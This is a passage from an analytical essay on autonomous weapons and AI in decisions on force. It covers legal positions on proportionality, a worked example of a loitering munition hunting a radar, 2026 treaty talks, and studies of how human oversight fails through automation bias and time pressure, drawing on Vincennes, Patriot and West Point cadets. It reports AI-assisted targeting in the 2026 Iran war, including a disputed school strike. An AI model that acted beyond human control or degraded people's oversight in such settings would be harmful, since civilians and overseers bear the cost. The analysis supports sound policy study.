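IHL is also anthropocentric in whom it protects. An attacker may not target civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and may not target soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. These rules concern the victims and have no bearing on who should decide to attack. If machines harmed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, a concern for protecting people would be a reason to use machines.

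The remaining sense concerns IHL's standards. *In bello* proportionality forbids "excessive" civilian harm, but there is no formula for weighing the destruction of a radar against the deaths of a busload of passengers. Courts therefore ask what a reasonable person would have concluded. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive casualties.

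The proportionality standard could mean that a reasonable person must make the judgement themselves, or only that the attack must be one a reasonable person would have approved. Negligence law takes the second approach when it compares a motorist with a careful driver, and a court could make the same comparison for a car that brakes by itself. Much of the dispute about autonomous weapons is about whether proportionality works the same way.

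### The Red Cross and judgement in advance

The ICRC holds that a person must make the judgement. It gives its reasons in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (current version December 2025).

The argument starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know what it will hit, or when or where. The user gives the weapon only a target profile, such as the radar signal or outline of a type of vehicle, but whether a strike is lawful depends on details that the profile leaves out. A lorry may be a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but a protected civilian vehicle an hour later.

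Nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated, so a person must make the legal judgement beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, although lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits that keep the number of possible outcomes small.

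The ICRC therefore does not require a person in the loop for every strike. It accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, and it cites existing defensive systems, which mostly shoot at missiles under human supervision, as examples of sensible limits in practice. It demands that a person know enough when activating the weapon to judge what it will do.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose effects its user can't adequately understand, predict and explain, which would probably include weapons that go on learning after launch. The other is any weapon that targets people. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who means to sell them remains protected, but one who is helping the enemy can lawfully be attacked during the theft, and no sensor can detect the difference.

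For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes these limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and not a hotel where soldiers happen to be staying.
- Their users must limit how long they operate, over what area and how many targets they engage.
- They may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person must supervise them and be able to stop them in time. Otherwise they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

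The ICRC derives much of this from existing law, but admits that IHL doesn't answer every question these weapons raise and that states disagree about what it already requires. That admission strengthens its case for a treaty but weakens its claim about present law. A commander can judge an attack in advance under much looser limits than the ICRC's, and whether that judgement was good enough will often be debatable.

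The duty to take precautions can also support either side of the argument. The ICRC points out that an attacker cannot excuse a failure to stop a weapon on the grounds that it was too fast for anyone to stop. If a slower weapon under human control was feasible and would have reduced the danger to civilians, the law may have required the attacker to use it. By the same reasoning, if the autonomous weapon would spare more civilians, the law may require the attacker to use that instead.

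### Deciding afresh, and deciding not to kill

Better sensors and more predictable software would answer many of the ICRC's concerns, but not those of Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Heyns objected to giving machines the power of life and death over people and called on states to suspend the development of weapons with that power. He held that a human being must decide each time whether to take a life, and take responsibility for its loss. A programmer who decides in advance that the weapon may kill anyone matching a description hasn't deliberated about any of the people who will die. Heyns considered this an affront to their dignity, even if a soldier would have killed the same people.

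Applied strictly, this principle would condemn much of ordinary warfare. A gunner who fires at a map reference knows nothing about the people there, and a sailor who lays a mine doesn't know which ship will strike it. Heyns allowed for this by referring to deliberation where it is feasible. Under this narrower principle, armies should not remove a chance to deliberate that they already have, which is a more modest requirement but easier to defend. It is a strong objection to replacing a sniper with a machine but hardly an objection to replacing a howitzer with one.

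Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue for human control on different grounds. They accept for the sake of argument that a machine may be more precise than a soldier and obey IHL more faithfully, but object that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without obliging them to. A machine that attacks whatever the rules allow would always use that permission to the full. They regard people's freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity and to keeping any humanity in war.

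George Orwell described going out to snipe at the enemy during the Spanish Civil War and seeing a man jump out of a trench and run in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because someone holding up his trousers seemed too plainly a fellow human being.

One reply is that an engineer could build restraint into a weapon, for instance by programming it not to fire at anyone who is unarmed. But nobody would have thought to program in Orwell's reason, and discretion matters largely because of such cases. A stronger reply is that soldiers also use their discretion to kill people the law protects. An army that keeps human judgement for the sake of mercy has to accept this cruelty as well, and which is more common is an empirical question. Soldiers under orders also have less freedom to refrain than the argument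 suggests, since an army may punish a sniper who lets the enemy go.

Shany and Shereshevsky find only some support for their requirement in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. Lawyers usually give IHL priority on the battlefield because it is more specific. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that human rights law might be more specific on a concern that nobody anticipated when states codified IHL. Few armies are likely to welcome this argument, since human rights law allows much less killing than IHL does.

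### The case that results are what count

Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013 that international humanitarian law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons and that their legality depends mainly on what they can do and where commanders use them. A weapon that can't tell a civilian from a soldier would be unlawful in a city, but it might be lawful in a desert or on open sea with no civilians.

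Proportionality is harder for them, because somebody has to put a value on a military advantage. They suggest that people could do this beforehand by fixing how much civilian harm would be acceptable for each type of target. Software could then estimate the likely harm, much as armed forces already do with standard procedures that account for the weapon, the building and the number of people nearby. People would have to keep the limits up to date, because the value of a target changes as a battle develops.

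This view is closer to the ICRC's than the slogans on each side suggest. Both leave value judgements to people and allow people to make them before the weapon finds its target. They differ mainly on how much can change between the judgement and the strike before the judgement becomes worthless.

Heller goes further and, like MacIntosh, questions whether human judgement is as good as people assume. He thinks critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on the result, and he cites decades of psychological research to show that nobody is like this. People notice evidence that fits what they already believe and overlook the rest. Lack of sleep damages their judgement, fear and anger make them more likely to see a threat or want revenge, and combat makes all of these problems worse.

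A 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq supports Heller on anger. About one in ten soldiers and Marines admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those who reported high anger were about twice as likely as others to have mistreated civilians. Because respondents were reporting their own conduct, the true figures may well have been higher.

Heller therefore argues that the machine should be compared with the soldiers who would actually do the job. He proposes certifying weapons instead of requiring human control over each use. Aviation authorities similarly test autopilots thoroughly before allowing airlines to use them.

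Certification would work best for the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones. In a trial with 1,000 vehicles, testers who know which ones are tanks can count the weapon's mistakes. They can then give the same task to tired human crews and compare the scores. Testers could assess many questions of distinction this way, but they would struggle with some, such as the motive of the thief at the military base.

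It would work much less well for proportionality, because the testers would have no agreed answers to score against. They would have to ask people whether the harm in each trial was excessive, and people disagree. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Statman and colleagues gave proportionality questions to military officers and academic experts on war, and found that their answers varied widely. Human decision-makers therefore provide less consistent protection than the ICRC might hope, but nobody can certify a machine as better at the task without first agreeing on what counts as better.

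Certification based on a weapon's good average record does not excuse a commander who uses it where it is likely to do badly, because IHL prohibits every disproportionate attack. The enemy will also try to create conditions in which the weapon does badly. The ICRC warns that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions between weapons make autonomous systems less reliable in war than in peacetime tests. The same deception can also work on every copy of a weapon, whereas two pilots may make different mistakes.

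### A radar beside a road

A single attack can illustrate the disagreement. A commander knows that an enemy air-defence radar is hidden along a country road, but not where. She launches a loitering munition, which circles over the area for up to two hours and dives on the radar when it detects the radar's signal. The radar is a military objective by nature. The difficulty is that nobody can predict the civilian traffic on the road.

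Suppose that the explosion endangers everyone within 50 metres and that the radar stands 30 metres from the road. The blast then covers an 80-metre stretch of road. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses this in 4.8 seconds. If 30 cars pass in an hour, the average number of cars in the danger area at any moment is 30 × 4.8 ÷ 3,600 = 0.04. With two people in each car, the commander can expect the strike to endanger 0.08 civilians, or roughly one for every 12 such strikes.

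An hour later, people start to flee a nearby town, and 300 cars an hour pass at 10 kilometres an hour with four people in each. A car takes 28.8 seconds to cross the danger area, so there are on average 300 × 28.8 ÷ 3,600 = 2.4 cars in it, carrying almost ten people. The expected harm is now 120 times what it was at launch.

In the ICRC's view, the commander must judge, when she activates the munition, whether the harm would be excessive. She has to consider all the traffic she could reasonably foresee, including an evacuation if there is fighting near the town. The attack is lawful only if destroying the radar would justify endangering the ten people as well. She may be able to show this if the radar is part of an air-defence system that her side is attacking as a whole. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons launched against radars in such an operation, and it allows the commander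 to assess the value of each strike in light of the wider attack. If the harm would still be excessive, she could cut the two hours to twenty minutes in the middle of the night, or use a munition with a video link so that an operator can call off the strike. Under the treaty the ICRC wants, she could not launch at all while civilian cars might be near the radar.

On Schmitt and Thurnher's approach, the commander also judges, but she sets part of her judgement as a limit that the munition applies later. She might decide that the radar is worth endangering at most two civilians. The munition counts the cars as it dives and turns away if there are too many. If it can turn away up to three seconds before impact, it only has to check for cars within 50 metres of the danger area, since a car further away can't get there in time even at full speed. During the evacuation it would detect the queue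 and abort, while the commander who relied on her forecast might have killed ten people.

Suppose that the bombers the radar threatened have turned back. Destroying the radar may now achieve very little, and even one civilian death might be excessive. Headquarters knows this but can't see the traffic on the road. The munition's sensors can detect that traffic, but its estimate of the radar's value is out of date. Taking both the traffic and the radar's current value into account requires a working radio link or a limit that expires quickly.

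Under certification, testers would do much of the assessment months earlier, by measuring how reliably the munition detected cars and turned away. Their results would be useful to the commander, but would not cover this road or the value of this radar. If the testers had not included slow, nose-to-tail traffic, she would also have no good reason to trust the munition during an evacuation.

| Approach | Who judges whether harm is excessive | When | On what information |
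|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | The commander | At activation | All the traffic she could reasonably foresee, and the radar's value at that time |
| Schmitt and Thurnher | The commander, by setting a limit that the munition applies | Before launch, with a check during the dive | The radar's value when she set the limit, and the traffic the munition can see |
| Heller's certification | Testers, for the munition's general performance | Before the armed forces adopt it | Results from trials on other roads |

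Heyns would want someone to have considered the people in the cars and the radar's crew before they died, while Shany and Shereshevsky would want someone to be free to spare them. An operator watching by video might see a single family car and decide not to attack the radar, although the law would have allowed the strike. A munition with a limit of two would attack even if there were two people in the car.

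### Amending the rule on proportionality

In 2025, the legal scholar Craig Martin proposed amending the law on proportionality as a middle course between prohibiting autonomous weapons and leaving the existing rules to cover them.

The radar case suggests that such an amendment might need to settle whether a commander may fix a limit on civilian harm in advance, how long that limit stays valid, and what should happen if the weapon loses contact with the people who know the target's value. The present rule does not address these questions. New wording could require a named commander to set the limit for each mission, with the limit lapsing after a short time, and could forbid the use of weapons that can't check for civilians just before they strike. This would allow the munition to use its better view of the road without letting it decide the radar's military value.

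States would probably find it easier to agree on a procedure like this than on any figure for acceptable deaths, but commanders might come to treat the limit as an allowance. A limit of two is supposed to stop the munition from endangering three people, but it could also lead an army to stop asking whether it needed to endanger two. The duty to minimise civilian harm would still apply, but a numerical limit is easier to follow than a general duty.

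Amending the rule would also take a long time. Several major military powers, including the United States and Israel, have never joined Additional Protocol I, although they accept a rule of proportionality as part of customary law. A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons might bind more of them, but only if they joined it.

### What governments have agreed

Governments began to discuss the subject under that convention in 2013, when its members asked for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. These affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use complies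 with international law, but this interaction may take various forms and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. The principles are not binding, and a government that relied entirely on careful programming could claim to follow them.

By December 2025 the expert group had a more detailed text, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use of the weapons complied with international law, and IHL in particular. It also called for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to prevent the weapons from significantly changing their own missions without human intervention. Several of these measures match the ICRC's. By August 2026, though, the draft no longer restricted the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*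 (2026), the ICRC asked for this restriction to be restored and for a new ban on weapons that target people.

The experts held their last session from 31 August to the early hours of 5 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one of the meetings, shows how difficult the drafting had become. The chair explained that he had deleted a paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

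The members agreed on a final version overnight. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the convention has 128 members, the text is not binding, and the United States had wanted more flexibility in the passages on human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and that it restricts weapons that can't comply. But the United States, Russia and others secured changes that removed the references to design and development, ethics, predictability and explainability.

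Governments also disagree about what they accepted. In a United Nations transcript from the final day, Turkey says it understands "control" and "human judgment" to set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia told a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Austria said the outcome fell well below its expectations but was a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. The commander and a critic could therefore both cite the text when arguing over whether setting a limit two hours before the munition strikes meets its requirement for human judgement.

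The review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the group is to use that time to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations.

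The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has been more willing to call for a treaty. In resolution 80/57, it asked the convention's members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported 156 votes in favour that year. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, which handles the Assembly's disarmament work, supported a further call for negotiations. But these resolutions can't bind the few governments that are furthest ahead with the weapons.

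### The missing rule on starting a war

None of these negotiating texts contains a rule about machines and the resort to force. The convention's preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on force, and the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023, listed a lower threshold for conflict among its concerns, but neither passage covers who may decide to start a war.

The December 2025 draft came closest, because it required human judgement to ensure compliance with international law as a whole, including the UN Charter. A government could have argued that a person must also judge whether a strike was lawful self-defence. According to Human Rights Watch, the version agreed in September covers only international humanitarian law, which makes that argument much harder.

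IHL would still apply to the strike in Phillips's case if it began an armed conflict. Someone would have to judge whether the machines could distinguish their targets and whether civilian deaths would be excessive. A military officer could make those judgments when setting up the system, without any decision by the cabinet.

The ICRC's proposals would outlaw Phillips's system, but for other reasons, namely that it targets people and operates over a vast area for an unlimited time. A government could avoid both objections with a weapon that watches a neighbour's missile launchers in an empty desert for one night and destroys them if they appear ready to fire. The launchers are military by nature, there are no civilians nearby, and an officer on the loop could stop the attack. This weapon could satisfy every limit on the ICRC's list and still start a war that no government had decided to fight.

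## Whether a person in or on the loop can supply the judgement that a decision for war needs

The officer watching the missile launchers in the desert could stop the attack, but that power is useful only if the officer can tell when to use it. The case for keeping a person in or on the loop depends on that person paying attention and understanding the system. Researchers have some evidence on how often people manage this, though nearly all of it concerns decisions about targets.

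### Deciding and merely assenting

An overseer makes the decision only if they would stop a bad recommendation from being carried out. If someone approves everything the machine proposes, the outcome is the same as if nobody were there. To do better, the overseer needs information, time, understanding and the power to refuse.

Suppose the system reports that the launchers are about to fire. To check the report, the officer needs information from outside the system, such as images from a second satellite or a call to an embassy, and time to get it and think about it. The officer also has to know that the software sometimes mistakes refuelling for preparations to launch, and that destroying the launchers would start a war. Finally, the officer has to be able to stop the attack by refusing. This is impossible if the missile is already beyond recall, and unlikely if officers who hesitate lose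 their commands.

Refusing an attack takes less authority than approving one. Vasili Arkhipov could block the torpedo on the submarine B-59 without having any right to take the Soviet Union to war. An officer who approves the desert strike commits the whole country to war, so a well-informed officer with plenty of time could be an excellent check on the system and still lack the proper authority to approve the strike.

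### A cruiser and two Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast. About seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles to them, but the captain had to authorise the launch, so a person was in the loop.

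The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain it was a descending F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to fit the data to what they feared. They thought the captain had acted reasonably on what he heard, but that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data.

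The Patriot, an American air-defence system, failed in the opposite way during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, because the criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working, and the Patriot crew lacked the communications that would have given them a wider picture. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

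The American investigation of the second shootdown found that the Patriot system had mistaken the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and called for operators to be more involved. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill friendly aircrew.

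Patriot crews are a standard example of people on the loop, because the system fires in automatic mode unless somebody stops it. But the crew that hit the Tornado launched the missile themselves, so they were in the loop. Being in the loop made little difference, because they lacked the time and the independent information to discover the mistake.

Both crews needed a way to know which machine outputs to trust, because telling crews to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but the opposite instruction might have saved the Tornado.

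### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The Patriot crews' error is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both errors in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point.

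Each cadet saw ten pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. Some of these features were partly or fully hidden, and the cadets had either seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

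Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials in these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. But the AI was right in about half of all these trials, so it could not mislead anyone in them. Using only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets' true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 12 per cent.

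The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. In practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. But the gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores.

Algorithm aversion seems far more common in the results, at about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for the public, but those figures are probably inflated. The cadets' figure represents 229 cases, out of roughly 258 trials in which the AI gave correct advice. Given how well they did in practice, most cadets can hardly have needed to change their answers in those trials, so the count probably includes many who were right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the machine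 from confidence in one's first answer.

They also describe the *Vincennes* incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. The Navy's findings fit that description only loosely, because the crew seem to have misread the data rather than considered and rejected it.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description in the experiment had nothing to do with whether the advice was correct, so the cadets were trusting a label. In a real command post, trusting such a label would be only as safe as the testing behind it.

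The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and had yet to command anyone. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped but could not prove it. The experiment also measured only what people do when a machine gives wrong advice. A person on the loop is at least as likely to face the other kind of automation bias, which is doing nothing because no alarm has sounded. Each cadet also had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, which many real users do not have to do.

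More accurate machines won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were constantly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. People overseeing a better machine may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer.

### A thousand targets in a day

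Time became a pressing issue in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, cites reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours.

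The rate of strikes isn't enough to determine how carefully people checked each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. If, hypothetically, 20 reviewers were always on duty and one of them examined each target, it would get about 29 minutes. With 2,000 reviewers, it would get 48 hours. Even so, 29 minutes isn't long to establish that a building no longer matches its database entry.

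A similar argument about time followed Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender, a system that identifies suspected fighters. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, quotes a report that officers often spent only 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, longer reviews would have changed little, because the reviewers' superiors had already set that level.

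Early in the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. NDTV reports that the strike killed an estimated 120 children and that the Pentagon announced an investigation. NOTUS describes the strike as a mistake and says the Americans had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because their data were out of date.

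People disagree about whether AI contributed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

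If old data caused the mistake, a human reviewer could have caught it only by checking something newer. NDTV reports that several targeting experts have suggested having software compare targets with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This added automation would give the reviewer a reason to stop.

All this concerns targeting. Political leaders in Washington and Jerusalem decided to begin the war, so none of it shows whether machines can be trusted with such a decision.

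### When the question is whether to fight

A cabinet considering war usually has more time than the crew of a Patriot air-defence system and can ask for more information, but it gets much less practice. The crew can train on thousands of radar tracks and learn afterwards which ones were hostile, whereas no government has gone to war on a machine's advice often enough to know how far to trust that advice.

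Surprise attacks are also rare, which makes alarms hard to interpret. Suppose one comes every ten years, and a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. In ten years it will produce about 3.65 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm has only a 22 per cent chance of being real, although the system is right on 99.9 per cent of days. If a leader accepted false alarms as often as the cadets accepted wrong advice, 8.3 per cent of the time, the state would start a mistaken war about once every 33 years. The cadets' rate should not be applied directly to a president, but the example shows that an error rate that seems low for identifying aircraft could be disastrous for starting wars.

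On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the warning, but he knew that the system was new and expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm. Petrov later put the odds that he had been right at about even, so his success depended partly on luck. Still, his knowledge of the system and of American strategy gave him reasons for doubt that were not on the screen.

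### Four complications

Erskine and Miller group the problems of using AI in decisions for war under four "complications", and edited a 2026 special issue around them.

The first is the displacement of human judgement. Governments try to predict what their rivals will do by assuming that the people on the other side feel fear, hesitate and send signals. In one of Deeks's scenarios in the special issue, two countries' underwater drones end up in conflict partly because one of them can't recognise a warning shot. A naval officer would recognise it, but that would help only if the officer learned of the shot before the drone responded. War games have tested whether machines make escalation more likely.

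Assaad and Williams argue that AI adds three kinds of complexity to an already complex decision: interactive and nonlinear complexity, software complexity, and dynamic complexity. The first poses a particular danger to an overseer. For example, one agency's software might forecast an attack, prompting the armed forces to go on alert. The rival might respond by moving its own troops, leading a second agency's software to forecast an attack too. The president would then have two forecasts that agree, but checking each program separately would not reveal that the first forecast had helped cause the second.

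A large government makes this more likely. The American intelligence community has 18 organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect them to use their own AI systems for their own purposes. A leader might then receive competing machine assessments, or a single compromise that hides the disagreement. Human oversight is harder when there are several decision processes and some feed into others.

The second complication is that people who use the machines may defer to them and, through lack of practice, lose the skills they would need to disagree. Erskine and Miller think leaders are more likely to hand over decisions if a fluent chatbot seems to have weighed the ethics.

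If a government relies on a model's output when it decides to go to war, the public and foreign governments may be unable to find out why it made that decision. A government that claims self-defence has to explain why it expected an attack, and citing a model's estimate that the risk was 87 per cent does not explain this. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war could examine minutes and memoranda, but a decision based on a model's output may leave no comparable record. Logan's article proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, so that a later inquiry could hold people accountable without a complete account of how they decided.

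The fourth complication is organisational. Müller and colleagues describe "integrators", who connect the developers of a system with the political and military leaders who use it. Integrators are easy to overlook, but their choices can determine what an overseer sees. If an integrator sets a display to show only threats with an estimated probability above 70 per cent, this prevents clutter, but it may also hide the hundred weaker warnings that came to nothing and would have taught a minister to doubt the next strong one. The minister can still refuse, but has less of the information needed to decide well.

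Erskine and Davis warn of a slower effect. They argue that as AI systems spread through a government, the government may become worse at learning from outside criticism, and so less responsive to international rules on force. Other contributors propose remedies within government. Heng recommends training for decision-makers and changes that counter groupthink, while Sienknecht proposes an advisory body whose members would take responsibility for decisions that nobody else can fairly answer for. This body might help after a bad war, but it could help prevent one only if it had a say before the decision was made.

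### Better forecasts and false confidence

Erskine and Miller report that one contributor to the special issue is less pessimistic, arguing that AI could help commanders by narrowing down and ranking their options, helping them picture a situation and offsetting fatigue. People do struggle with these things in a crisis, when they may not have slept for two days.

Renic accepts that human judgement sets a low standard. Governments have long overestimated their chances of winning and underestimated their likely losses. They also make the opposite mistake, as when experts in Russia and the West expected Ukrainian resistance to collapse quickly in February 2022. A machine has no grievances to avenge, and it might spot patterns in large amounts of data that advisers would miss.

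Renic doubts that a machine can estimate the probability of success, because the parties first have to decide what success is. For Ukraine it might mean surviving as an independent state, recovering the land lost since 2022, or also retaking Crimea. If the chances of these were a hypothetical 90, 40 and 10 per cent, a system that reported a single number would have settled the political question of what counts as success without anyone noticing.

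Leaders can also easily measure the wrong things. American leaders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead and underestimated North Vietnam's will to keep fighting. Renic thinks a good forecasting system in 2011 would have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory over Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. That forecast would not have helped anyone who failed to ask what would happen to Libya afterwards.

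Limited strikes also raise the question of whether they will escalate into war. Renic worries here about action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive when they might do better to stay put. If software presents a leader with five ranked ways to strike, waiting can look like a failure to choose. Such software also matters for the criterion of last resort, because narrowing the military options quickly may leave no time to devise a diplomatic one.

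Some of Renic's technical complaints, such as AI systems that invent facts, may matter less as models improve, but his point about defining success will remain. That objection is strongest when ministers ask a machine whether a war can be won, and much weaker when they ask how long the ammunition will last. A cabinet could also use a machine to challenge its own optimism by asking for the most likely ways the war could fail. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests automation bias falls most when a system's design makes people engage critically with its advice and check it independently. Ministers could start by committing to an answer before seeing the machine's, as the cadets did.

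### What governments have promised

American policy on human control rests on a phrase in a Department of Defense directive from 2012, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Designers must allow the commanders and operators of weapons with autonomous functions to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department also requires such weapons to have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Tan explains that the department's categories include semi-autonomous weapons, which roughly match "in the loop", and operator-supervised ones, which are closest to "on the loop". The same phrase applies to all the categories without specifying how much judgement is appropriate.

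A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. But the quoted clause requires only a design that allows people to exercise judgement, which could mean setting the limits of a mission and then letting the weapon choose its targets.

The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it does not cover an automatic cyber counterattack or software that advises a president to strike. Erskine and Miller think these are two of the main ways AI could lead a state into war.

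The latest revision of the directive listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026) is from January 2023. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which a person on the loop could provide. The White House also wants to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that American forces depend on. This partly addresses a concern in the special issue that states may lose some of their independence in decisions on force to their technology suppliers.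 It would also prevent a supplier from stopping a use of its system that it thought was wrong.

The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine says that AI is expected to initiate some actions while people monitor it, and that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". NDTV reports that the doctrine also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. The doctrine says clear ethical guidelines are needed but does not provide them.

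Congress may put part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and preserve the "ultimate human responsibility" of commanders and operators. NOTUS reports that the bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and would require human judgement in planning attacks without specifying what that judgement involves.

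Governments have been more specific about who decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Besides the American pledge and the understanding between Biden and Xi, Erskine and Miller cite a 2022 paper in which France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control of decisions on nuclear use. In 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

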